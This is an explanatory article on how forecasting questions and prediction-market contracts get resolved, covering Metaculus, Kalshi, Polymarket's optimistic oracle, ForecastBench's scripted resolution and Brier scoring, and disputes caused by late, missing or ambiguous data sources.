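# Automated and Language-Model Resolution of Forecasting Questions

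## How a forecasting question gets its answer

A forecasting question is about a future event and has an answer that people can check later. Forecasters reply with a probability, and a scoring rule compares that probability with what happened. On a prediction market, traders instead buy and sell a contract that typically pays $1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO, so the price serves as a rough probability. In both settings, a person, a script or a language model has to decide what the answer turned out to be. That decision is the question's *resolution*, and whoever or whatever makes it is the *resolver*.

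People still do much of the work of resolving questions on the large forecasting platforms and markets. Researchers who test the forecasting skill of AI systems have begun to use programs instead. Some programs look up the answer in published data, as the benchmark ForecastBench does for many of its questions. Others use a language model that searches the web and applies the question's written rules. Several groups have proposed using language models for markets too, where the answer determines who gets paid.

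### One question, from wording to verdict

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reprints a question from the forecasting platform Metaculus that has all the usual parts. The title states the question, which is whether the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* will be first on Spotify's podcast charts on March 31, 2025. The description contains a link to a news article and a reminder to set the chart to the United States and to "Top Podcasts". The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for what counts as YES or NO. Here, the answer is YES if the show is exactly first "when checked by Metaculus on or after March 31, 2025", and NO otherwise. The criteria link to Spotify's chart page, which makes that page the *resolution source*, the authority on the outcome.

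Even this question is ambiguous in places. The title specifies a day, but the criteria allow a check on any later day. If the show led on March 31 but had slipped to second by the time an administrator looked on April 3, the question would resolve YES by the title but NO by the criteria. The country setting appears only in the description, which Metaculus ranks below the criteria when the two conflict. Read literally, "NO otherwise" also applies if Spotify has taken the page down. A Metaculus administrator can resolve these ambiguities with common sense, but anyone who writes a program to resolve the question has to decide these cases in advance or leave them to a language model's interpretation.

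A resolver also needs to be able to answer "too early". Nobody can resolve the Rogan question before March 31. Other questions can resolve early in only one direction. For example, Bosse and colleagues' own set includes one on whether the US drug regulator would approve the eye medicine reproxalap by the end of 2025. An approval in November would settle that question as YES immediately, but a NO has to wait for the deadline. Human resolvers also sometimes decide too early. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, describes how Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market, incorrectly settled several markets on American football teams' season wins in January 2026. A Kalshi moderator blamed determinations made too early. Traders who had correctly bet on more than 10.5 wins for the San Francisco 49ers at first got only their stakes back, and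 Kalshi paid them in full after the story had spread.

Some questions are *annulled*, or declared to have no valid outcome. Forecasts on them are not scored, or the market refunds the bets. Metaculus labels such a question "Ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not properly account for them. Bosse and colleagues put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%. In a random sample of 100 of their own machine-written questions, an expert forecaster found three that needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data.

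### The Brier score

Once a question has a verdict, researchers code it as 1 for YES or 0 for NO and compare it with the forecast. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome over $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to YES on question $i$, and $o_i$ is the outcome. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the Rogan question 80% and it resolves YES. The squared difference is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it had resolved NO, the squared difference would have been 0.64. Suppose the forecaster also gave 30% and 60% to two other questions, and both resolved NO. Their squared differences are 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score over all three questions is 0.49 divided by 3, or about 0.163. A forecaster who gives every question 50% scores 0.25 regardless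 of the outcomes.

An annulled question is left out of the score. If the resolver annuls the question with the 60% forecast, the score falls from 0.163 to 0.065, although the forecasts haven't changed. The effect is extreme here because there are only three questions, but the resolver's choices directly affect the score that researchers report as forecasting skill. For comparison, the best model that Bosse and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134 on their full set of 1,499 questions.

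### Why resolving differs from forecasting

The same language model can forecast and resolve questions, but the two tasks have little in common. A forecaster reasons about something still uncertain, and the main test is calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A resolver has to establish whether something happened in a period that has ended. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compares this to fact verification, which involves finding evidence for a claim and classifying the claim. A NO does not show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but a resolver that returns YES when the podcast was second has made a mistake.

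Habits that help a forecaster can therefore hurt a resolver. Good forecasters rely on base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. About 71% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved NO, so a resolver that always answered NO would be right about 71% of the time without checking any sources. The distinction between forecasting and resolving blurs when evidence is thin. If a search finds no notice from an obscure agency, the resolver has to estimate, as a forecaster would, how likely it is that the agency issued one anyway.

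The resolver must also apply the question's rule to the facts, and two resolvers can reach different outcomes from the same facts. In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B appeared on stage in the Super Bowl halftime show, danced, and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket both had markets on whether she would perform, and both had the same broadcast as evidence. Kalshi's rules distinguished performing from dancing in the background, and the company found the outcome ambiguous. It settled at the last traded price, which paid YES holders 26 cents per contract and NO holders 74. Polymarket's rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and its YES holders received the full dollar, as Shepstone recounts.

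### How people resolve questions now

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question on the platform. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can, since a forecaster who read the text correctly should not lose points because someone else interprets the question's intent differently. Administrators do have some discretion to clarify an open question, replace a source that is no longer available with a functional equivalent, or re-resolve a question if the first resolution was wrong. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a Resolution Council of one or more people who decide how the question resolves.

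Much of the effort goes into a question before it opens. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a "clairvoyance test", which Metaculus credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could tell for certain whether its criteria had been met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because states now fight without declaring war. The guidelines also recommend a fallback in case the question's source stops publishing.

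Kalshi works more like a conventional exchange. Each contract names its "source agencies", the bodies whose data determine the outcome. One of Kalshi's sports templates, *ENTITYOUTCOME*, ranks the competition's governing body first, followed by its official website, then broadcasters and news agencies. Under this template, revisions made after the contract expires do not count. Kalshi's markets team decides how the contract resolves. Traders can request settlement, but the request is not binding.

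Kalshi can send hard cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Under its January 2025 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of whom must be public directors, meaning board members without material ties to the exchange. Kalshi decides at its "sole discretion" whether to open a review, so traders cannot convene the committee. The exchange can also settle a contract at the last traded price, as it did with Cardi B. In March 2026 it filed a rule that does the same when the person at the centre of a contract dies and lets the committee set a fair value if needed, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

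Polymarket's international site hands most verdicts to outsiders. It runs on a blockchain, where the contract that pays the winners cannot look at the world for itself. It needs an *oracle*, a mechanism that reports the real outcome to it. Polymarket uses an *optimistic oracle* built by a project named UMA, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it in time. Polymarket describes the process as follows:

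1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. A challenge window of two hours opens. If nobody objects, the market pays out on the proposed answer, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses the whole bond.
3. Anyone who objects posts a bond of the same size. The first objection does not lead to a vote. It starts a new round with a fresh proposal.
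4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's digital token. They debate the evidence online for 24 to 48 hours.
5. The token holders vote, which takes about 48 hours more, and the result is the resolution.

An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, and a disputed one takes four to six days. Kota reports that users dispute about 1.5% of proposals to UMA's oracle. A Polymarket spokeswoman said in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* that 0.2% of contracts end in a vote. One contract that reached a vote in early December 2026 concerned activity in the Bitcoin wallets thought to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that traders had challenged two YES proposals in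 a row.

The design takes little work because a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it. It works as long as someone is watching during those two hours and can put up $750 to dispute a wrong answer. If the question goes to a vote, each token adds weight to its holder's vote, and voters who end up in the minority are penalized. This rewards agreement with the majority, which rewards accuracy only if the holders of most of the voting weight are trying to report the truth, and some voters have bets on the questions they decide. Polymarket's staff can also influence the outcome by publishing "additional context" on the rules after trading has begun. Shepstone cites an analysis that found UMA's voters have never overturned such a clarification.

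### Why automate, and by which route

The most obvious reason to automate resolution is the labour it takes. When Bosse and colleagues had people resolve questions by hand, using AI but carefully checking its output, each question took 13 minutes on average, and the slowest took 55. These questions were meant to be easy, because the researchers had instructed their question-writing program to produce questions that a person could settle within about 10 minutes, and had filtered out those that looked hard to resolve. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so the time needed for resolution already limits what people get to forecast.

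Thirteen minutes per question adds up because each question yields only a single yes or no, so a study needs many of them. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22. On any single question, the better forecaster does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. The expected gap of 0.01 reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, which would take more than 70 hours to resolve. Bosse and colleagues' full set of 1,499 would take about 325 hours, or roughly eight working weeks.

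The usual argument for automating market resolution is scale. Kota puts Polymarket's 2025 trading volume at more than $33 billion and argues that an internal team like Kalshi's cannot keep up with thousands of markets at once. That is plausible, and Kalshi has been hiring for a sports team whose work includes automated settlement. The hours traders wait are a poor measure of the problem, though. On its help page *Market Outcomes*, Kalshi gives a range from one hour to more than twelve and explains that the delay usually depends on when the source agency's data arrive. A faster resolver would wait for the same data. The stronger case for automation is the staff time each extra market takes, especially when someone has to read and interpret evidence.

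There are two main ways to take people out of the process. The first is to have a program read a value from a named dataset and compare it with a threshold. Polymarket already does this for short-term markets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down. A data feed supplies an average price at the start and another at the end, and the market resolves Up if the final price is equal or higher. The same observations always give the same result, and nobody has to propose or dispute an outcome. The second is to have a language model search for evidence, read it against the criteria and give a verdict. This method can handle questions that no data feed covers, such as one in Bosse and colleagues' set on whether Russia or China would "explicitly declare" that they will not apply renewed UN sanctions on Iran. It also brings back the problem of interpreting the criteria, which divided Kalshi and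 Polymarket over Cardi B.

Either code or a language model could resolve the Rogan question. If Spotify offered its chart as a dated file, a few lines of code would be enough. If the chart is on a web page where the reader must first pick a country and a chart, a language model may have to look it up, and Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents have trouble with pages that load their data only after a click.

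## Resolving questions from published data

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous test of how well language models forecast. The institute uses scripts to look up every outcome, so its staff don't have to read evidence and decide what happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the design.

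Every night at midnight UTC, the system fetches new questions and the latest values from nine sources and stores them in a question bank. Every two weeks, the institute releases a sample of questions from the bank. The original sets had 1,000 questions, partly so that nobody could answer them by hand in the 24 hours allowed. After each release, a program checks every night which answers are available, scores the forecasts and updates the leaderboard.

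GPT-4o mini sorts questions by topic and filters out poor ones at the start, but language models seem to have no role in resolution. According to Ecosyste.ms' *forecastbench*, which lists the project's code, the scripts that tag and check questions require OpenAI's and Anthropic's software libraries, while the script that resolves forecasts requires only ordinary tools for storing files and handling tables.

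The bank had 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it. Of these, 4,375 were *dataset questions*, which the programs write from five sources of published data: ACLED, DBnomics, FRED, Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. The other 2,060 were *market questions*, which the programs copy from four platforms where people forecast or bet: Polymarket (915 questions), Metaculus (722), Manifold (405) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (18).

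### A temperature question from template to score

One of Karger and colleagues' examples is about the weather station at Abbeville in northern France. The question is whether the station's average temperature will be higher on the resolution date than on the day forecasts are due. The wording comes from a template with blanks for the two dates. The numbers come from Météo-France by way of DBnomics, a site that collects statistics from many public providers. The question goes through these steps:

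1. On July 12, 2024, the program wrote the question and recorded the latest temperature, 17.95°C, for forecasters to see.
2. Forecasts were due on July 21. That day's temperature is the one to beat, and it did not exist yet when the program wrote the question.
3. The program filled in eight resolution dates: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after July 21. Forecasters gave a separate probability for each.
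4. Once Météo-France has published the figure for a resolution date, the script compares it with the figure for July 21. If the later value is higher, the answer is YES, or 1. Otherwise it is NO, or 0.
5. The script calculates the forecast's Brier score.

Suppose Abbeville averaged 18.4°C on July 21 and 20.1°C on July 28 (these temperatures are invented). The seven-day question resolves YES without any interpretation, and a forecaster who gave it 60% scores 0.16.

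The written criteria for this question are loose. It resolves to "the value" at a certain web address once the data is out, with no rule for converting a temperature to YES or NO. The comparison is in the question's title, and the script carries it out. Forecasters are unlikely to misunderstand this question, but if a question's text and the code disagree, the code determines the score until someone notices. Automation adds this risk, because a human resolver reads the text itself.

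Scoring the forecasts with the longest horizons also depends on someone keeping the scripts running. The last Abbeville forecast comes due on July 19, 2034, but the benchmark's grant from Open Philanthropy lasts only until mid-2027. If the funding is not renewed, Karger and colleagues promise to keep the datasets online, which would let others finish the scoring.

### What the program compares in each dataset

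Most of the templates, like Abbeville's, compare a later value with an earlier one. The table gives the size of each dataset in the bank that Karger and colleagues described.

| Dataset | Contents | Questions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Political violence and protests by country | 3,220 | Events in the 30 days before the resolution date, against an average from before the forecast date |
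| DBnomics | Public statistics, such as French temperatures | 52 | Value on the resolution date, against value on the forecast date |
| FRED | Economic series from the St. Louis Federal Reserve | 166 | Value on the resolution date, against value on the forecast date |
| Wikipedia | Facts in articles, such as sports records | 428 | The article's later content, against what it showed before |
| Yahoo Finance | Market prices | 509 | A later price, against an earlier one |

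*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from the round of September 28, 2025. The FRED question is whether the Cleveland Federal Reserve's measure of 30-year expected inflation will have risen a year later. The Wikipedia question is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley after 30 days. To resolve the Wikipedia question, the script has to find a name on a web page instead of reading a number from a file.

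ACLED questions need some arithmetic because a country's count for a single day would usually be zero. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025, than its 30-day average over the 360 days before the forecast date. If there were 24 riots in those 360 days, the average is 2, and the question resolves YES with three or more riots in the final window. For a country with only three riots in 360 days, the average is 0.25, so a single riot resolves the question YES.

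ACLED supplied half of the questions in the bank, so the original design drew equally from all nine sources to keep ACLED from dominating. ForecastBench doesn't need anyone to adjudicate the questions themselves, but it relies on judgments that other people have already made for their own purposes. Someone has to decide whether an incident was a riot or a protest before it can enter ACLED's database, and volunteers write and edit Wikipedia's articles.

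The institute also keeps checking the datasets after a question resolves. If a source revises a figure, the script rescores the question with the latest value. The Kalshi sports template described earlier, by contrast, excludes revisions made after a contract expires. Late or missing figures are harder to handle because the script has nothing to compare.

### Combined questions

Half of each original 1,000-question set consisted of *combination questions*, which pair two questions from the same source. A forecaster gives four probabilities: that both events happen, that only the first does, that only the second does, and that neither does. A pair of dataset questions with eight horizons therefore requires 32 forecasts.

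Combination questions need no evidence beyond the answers to the two questions they combine. The script sets the outcome that occurred to 1 and the other three to 0. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to both, 20% to only the first, 10% to only the second and 30% to neither, and only the first event happens. The squared differences are 0.16, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.09, for an average of 0.225.

That is a poor score here, because a forecaster who knows nothing can average 0.1875 by giving each outcome 25%. On ordinary questions it would beat 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Brier scores on combined questions are therefore not comparable with scores on single ones.

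Karger and colleagues paired questions from a bank of 6,435, which gave them more than six million possible questions. These pairs test whether a forecaster understands how events are related, for example that a recession makes a stock-market record less likely. They don't add new facts about the world, though, and a mistake in resolving one question spreads to every pair that includes it.

### Market questions copy the platform's verdict

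ForecastBench has no data series to check for a market question. One example from Metaculus is whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. Metaculus' criteria are about exports, but ForecastBench's only criterion is that the question resolves to whatever the Metaculus page shows.

The script can copy that verdict perfectly and still record a wrong answer, because it repeats any mistake or disputed reading of the criteria by the Metaculus administrators. For a Polymarket question, the verdict may have come from an undisputed proposal or a vote of token holders. For the question about Cardi B's halftime appearance, the script would have copied Polymarket's YES without checking whether dancing on stage counted as a performance.

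All of ForecastBench is therefore automated, but only its dataset half resolves questions without an adjudicator. The two halves also differ in annulments. Metaculus annuls some of its questions, but the resolution files that Karger and colleagues describe have no separate code for an annulled question. The files have a number for the outcome and a true-or-false flag for whether the question has resolved.

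### Scoring a market question before it closes

Many market questions stay open for years, and the Cavendish question may not close until the end of 2034. In the original design, the program compared each forecast with the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day until the question resolved. The 2024 preprint of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues) called this crowd forecast a "proxy resolution value". If a forecaster says 30% and the crowd says 40%, the temporary score is 0.1², or 0.01. When the platform resolves the question, the program replaces that score with 0.49 for a YES or 0.09 for a NO.

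There is a good argument for this. If the crowd's probability $c$ is correct, a forecast $f$ has an expected final score of:

$$E[(f-o)^2] = (f-c)^2 + c(1-c)$$

The temporary score is the first term. The second term is the same for every forecaster, so leaving it out doesn't change who is expected to do better. But this only works if the crowd is right. If 30% is the better estimate, the forecaster loses points for disagreeing with the crowd, at least until the question closes.

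The temporary scores also look too good compared with final ones. Someone who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25 on resolved questions, but scored only 0.165 on the 77 market questions in the preprint's comparison with human forecasters, so at least a third of those questions must still have been open.

Scoring against the crowd also rewards copying it. Prompts on the main leaderboard can include a recent market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of the 122 were identical. Copying is sensible even on resolved questions, because market prices are usually accurate, but it shows little about how well the model forecasts on its own.

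### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The institute redesigned the benchmark in October 2025. Each round now has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and the two halves count equally toward the overall score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the scoring code, describes one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. That leaves no room for the four-way combination forecasts, so the institute has apparently dropped them.

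The redesign also introduced a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*, because a model released in 2026 answers different questions from one released in 2024. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates how hard each question was from the scores of everyone who answered it. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the program subtracts the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster who copies the market price from the day forecasts were due gets an adjusted score of zero. Suppose that price was 80% and the question resolves YES. The market scores 0.04, a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, and that forecaster's adjusted score is −0.03.

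Open questions no longer seem to count. Dominus recalculated the market score of the *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, using only their 57 resolved market questions, and got 75.58, compared with 75.6 on the leaderboard. Market prices now serve as a benchmark for forecasters instead of standing in for the answer. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, although that price was about ten days newer than the one in their prompts.

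Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown scores on a scale where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define this *Brier Index* as:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%$$

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100% and constant answers of 50% score 50%. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. A reader pointed out that this is wrong about the index. On a single question, someone who believes the chance is 70% has an expected index of 58% if they answer 70%, but 70% if they answer 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained in an addendum that the leaderboard's ranking isn't affected, because the program averages the Brier scores before converting them.

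The index can change even when the forecasts stay the same. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024. Dominus attributes the fall to the conversion, which adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to each forecaster's adjusted score. That average rose by more than a third as harder questions resolved. Index values from the same day can still be compared fairly, but a value from April can't be compared with one from August.

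In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* still listed the same five datasets and four platforms as the original paper. It also announced updated dataset questions for autumn 2026, along with questions that require a range of values instead of a yes-or-no forecast.

### The same method with money at stake

Polymarket's short-term price markets use the same kind of comparison to decide who gets paid. The prices come from Chainlink, an oracle (a service that supplies outside data to blockchain contracts). These markets first covered cryptocurrencies. On October 30, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Polymarket launches 15-minute gold, silver contracts via Chainlink data feed* that Chainlink was the official oracle for new contracts on whether gold and silver would go up or down.

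A price feed is useful for 15-minute markets because it can supply the closing price immediately. Polymarket's optimistic oracle, by contrast, allows two hours for objections to a proposed answer.

Even a rule this simple needs a convention for unchanged values. Polymarket's cryptocurrency markets count an unchanged price as Up, while the Abbeville question counts an unchanged temperature as NO. Either convention works if traders or forecasters know it beforehand. The timing of corrections matters more when money is involved, because ForecastBench can rescore a question later, but a market that has paid the winners can't easily take the money back. Traders also have a reason to push the price at the moment of settlement, whereas people have little to gain from manipulating the temperature reading at Abbeville.

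In October 2026 Polymarket announced a larger change, Protocol V2, which replaces the blockchain contracts that new markets run on. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that V2 includes an "OracleAggregator" that can take resolutions from Chainlink, UMA and other data sources. According to CoinGape's *Polymarket Unveils Protocol V2*, Chainlink is for questions where it already has a price feed, and UMA's optimistic oracle is for the rest. Chainlink had settled more than $7 billion in Polymarket trading volume before the announcement, so V2 mostly builds an existing arrangement into the new contracts.

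Polymarket ran test markets on V2 in October and tentatively scheduled new markets to switch on November 2. Existing markets stay on the old contracts. Several security firms have audited V2, and one, Certora, also formally verified the code. These checks can show that the contracts pay out correctly for a given answer, but not that the oracle's answer is right.

### Narrow questions, in large numbers

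The main limitation of this approach is that it only works for questions that have a data series. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most important questions don't have one, and give the example of whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. A benchmark built only from datasets would leave out much of what people want forecasts for.

Critics also argue that the dataset questions give AI an advantage. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects to people citing ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard as evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters, because that leaderboard includes only dataset questions. It compares this to grading a student on the multiple-choice section and skipping the essays. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute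 partly agrees. It considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting in some ways, since dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates. However, Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as those on commodity prices, are much like dataset questions.

Another problem is that questions from the same series tend to be correlated. The Abbeville question compares all eight resolution dates with the temperature on July 21, 2024. If that day was unusually hot, all eight are more likely to resolve NO. Five of the resolution dates fall in late July of various years. Suppose, for simplicity, that the temperatures on all these days are independent draws from the same distribution. Each later day then has a 50% chance of being warmer than the first. But two later days are both warmer whenever the first is the coolest of the three, which happens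 a third of the time, not a quarter. The correlation between two answers is therefore:

$$\rho = \frac{1/3 - 1/4}{1/2 \times 1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

With that correlation, the five answers contain about as much information as $5/(1 + 4\rho)$, or 2.1, independent ones. Other French weather stations also add less information than they seem to, because a heatwave affects many of them at once. Karger and colleagues use significance tests that assume questions are independent, and warn that correlation could make differences between models look more certain than they are. They expect the variety of topics and sources to limit the problem, but had not yet measured it.

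Some dataset questions are also too easy. Abbeville is almost certain to be colder in January than in July, and a swimming record will probably survive another 30 days. But calling the whole set "trivial" goes too far. In the 2024 comparison, which covered the 7-day and 30-day horizons, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.135 on dataset questions, and the best language model listed by Karger and colleagues scored 0.155. Trivial questions would produce scores near zero, well below both of these. Market questions have the same weakness. Dominus found that about half of them had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

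In return, the institute gets many answers for little work. With up to eight dates each, 250 dataset questions produce as many as 2,000 forecasts to score per model. Looking up 2,000 answers by hand would take 33 hours, even at one minute each. Because of the short horizons, a new model typically has the 225 resolved dataset questions it needs for the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission. Each question links to its data, and the institute publishes its code and past changes to the resolutions, so outsiders can check individual answers as well as the totals.

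The extra answers, such as those from more temperature questions, reduce uncertainty only in the dataset half of the score. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions, and each group counted for half of their overall result.

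## When the data source is late, silent or ambiguous

A forecasting question can name its data source without specifying when to check it, or what to do if the figure never appears or later changes. A human resolver can notice the gap and ask someone, but a script returns whatever its code produces, even if the programmer never considered the case.

### The source lags the event

In November 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on the day the US government shutdown would end. The resolution source was the website of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which posts whether federal offices are open. The winning date would be the first day OPM announced that the government was no longer shut down.

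President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, about two and a half hours before midnight Eastern time. OPM didn't update its page until November 13, so bets that the shutdown would end on November 12 lost. In *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama*, Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025) describe traders buying November 12 at more than 90 cents because it looked like "free money". The price peaked at 97 cents shortly before the signing, fell to 72 cents by 11 p.m. and dropped to 1 cent at midnight.

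The rule was clear, and Polymarket had put a large "Read the rules" banner on the market. According to the rule text on Struct, a site that lists Polymarket's markets, if OPM announced on November 10 that the government would reopen on November 11, the market would resolve to November 10. The text has no provision for an announcement made after the shutdown is over.

A one-day lag matters only if a deadline falls within it. Polymarket ran a second market with date ranges of several days, which used the same OPM page and drew $40.2 million in trading, according to Accrue's *When will the Government shutdown end?* The November 12–15 range covered both the signing and the website update, and Orrery's *The market moved* shows it trading at 100 cents.

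Polymarket later used a rule that would have made November 12 the winner. In its market on how long a shutdown beginning by February 14, 2026, would last, the shutdown ends on the day the president signs the funding bill or it otherwise becomes law, according to Accrue's *How long will the Government Shutdown last?* The start still depends on OPM's announcement, so a late announcement would make the shutdown look shorter than it was.

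Without that clause, a script that monitors OPM's page returns November 13, as the rule requires. It has to check often, because checking only once a day could date the change a day late. A script that records dates in UTC would wrongly return November 13 even under the improved rule, because the signing took place at about 9:30 p.m. in Washington, which was 2:30 a.m. on November 13 in UTC.

### The event is on time but the proof is late

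The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, held more than 840,000 bitcoin in May 2026. Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy would sell any by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on May 31. The original rule, as Struct reproduces it, names information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers) as the primary sources, with credible reporting as a supplement.

On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million. The sale was roughly 0.004% of its holdings, but the market was on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin at all. By the time of the filing, someone had already proposed resolving the market to NO, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*.

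Traders with YES shares argued that the sale was what counted and the filing was only evidence of it. The filing reported the company's bitcoin activity as of 4 p.m. on May 31, almost eight hours before the deadline. Traders with NO shares replied that nobody had publicly confirmed a sale before the deadline, and that a filing from June 1 shouldn't count for a market that had closed the day before. Coin Insider describes both positions and reports about $145 million in trading on the May 31 deadline.

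The original wording favours YES, since it sets a deadline for the sale and not for the proof. But a practical argument for NO is that the market has to pay out eventually. If late proof always counts, a NO can never be final, because the company might reveal a May sale in August.

Polymarket settled the matter on June 1 by adding a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Traders disputed two NO proposals, which sent the question to the holders of UMA's token. They backed NO with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The size of that majority is weak evidence of what the original rule meant, because the holders voted after Polymarket had added its note. One trader, who said he had lost $500,000, complained that the note left voters no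 choice. Another had bought almost 50,000 YES shares for about $35,000, or 70 cents each, and got nothing.

The same filing led Polymarket's June 30 market to resolve YES, according to Coin Insider's *Polymarket Splits Strategy BTC Sale Markets*. The two outcomes are consistent if the question is whether Strategy will both sell bitcoin and disclose the sale by the deadline, but few people would have read the disclosure requirement into the original wording.

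One more sentence in the rule would have prevented the dispute. The rule could have counted a May sale if Strategy disclosed it by June 7, for example, or excluded any sale not disclosed by May 31. Without such a sentence, a script's answer depends on when someone runs it. At midnight on May 31 it finds no sale and returns NO, but two days later it returns YES. Watching the blockchain might not help, because a transfer out of a company's wallet can be a move between its own accounts.

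Naming the right type of document isn't enough either. In *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, gives a sample instruction to resolve questions "against SEC filings, not press coverage". That would have pointed everyone to Strategy's filing without telling them whether June 1 was too late. More usefully, FutureSearch also suggests that criteria are too loose if AI forecasters reason about what a question means instead of what will happen. Running a forecaster on the Strategy question before it opened might have exposed the gap.

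### The source never publishes

Three questions in the sample from Bosse and colleagues needed annulling, one of them because of the 2025 shutdown. The other two were faulty from the start because the sources their criteria allowed didn't publish the required data.

Both faulty questions had passed a check designed to catch this. A language-model agent had to open the source if it was already known, confirm that any section or column named in the question existed, and try to read the current value. A question stayed in the set only if the agent was more than 95% confident that another agent could resolve it. The check should have found that a source lacked the necessary figures, though it couldn't be expected to predict a shutdown. The automated resolver then annulled only one of the three questions and resolved the other two as YES or NO.

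With an ordinary script, the result depends on how the programmer handled an empty field. The script may stop with an error, leave the question open indefinitely, or treat the blank as a zero, which is worse because the result looks like a real answer. Another question in the set was whether US Customs and Border Protection would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. If the agency had published nothing, a script that turned blanks into zeros would have returned NO. A literal reader would also have answered NO, because the agency would not have reported 800 pounds. But the missing report would give no information about how much fentanyl officers had seized.

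The missing clause is a deadline for the data, with instructions for what to do if it passes. For the fentanyl question, the clause could require the resolver to wait until the end of January, then use a named substitute, and annul the question if the substitute has no figure either. A shutdown may only delay an agency's figures, but it can also prevent the agency from collecting the data at all, in which case a script without a deadline would wait forever.

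A source can also publish the right information without recording when it appeared. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety programme on its website between October 15 and December 31. Someone who opens the page in January can see the awards but can't tell whether they were already there on October 14. Gemini 3 Pro accepted a "last updated" date inside the window as proof, but that date shows only that someone edited the page. Depending on its instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found old copies of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

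A script that looks only in January would return YES for any list it finds. Question writers can prevent this by requiring saved copies of the page from the start and end of the window, and by naming the archive to use if nobody saved them.

### The source changes its figures

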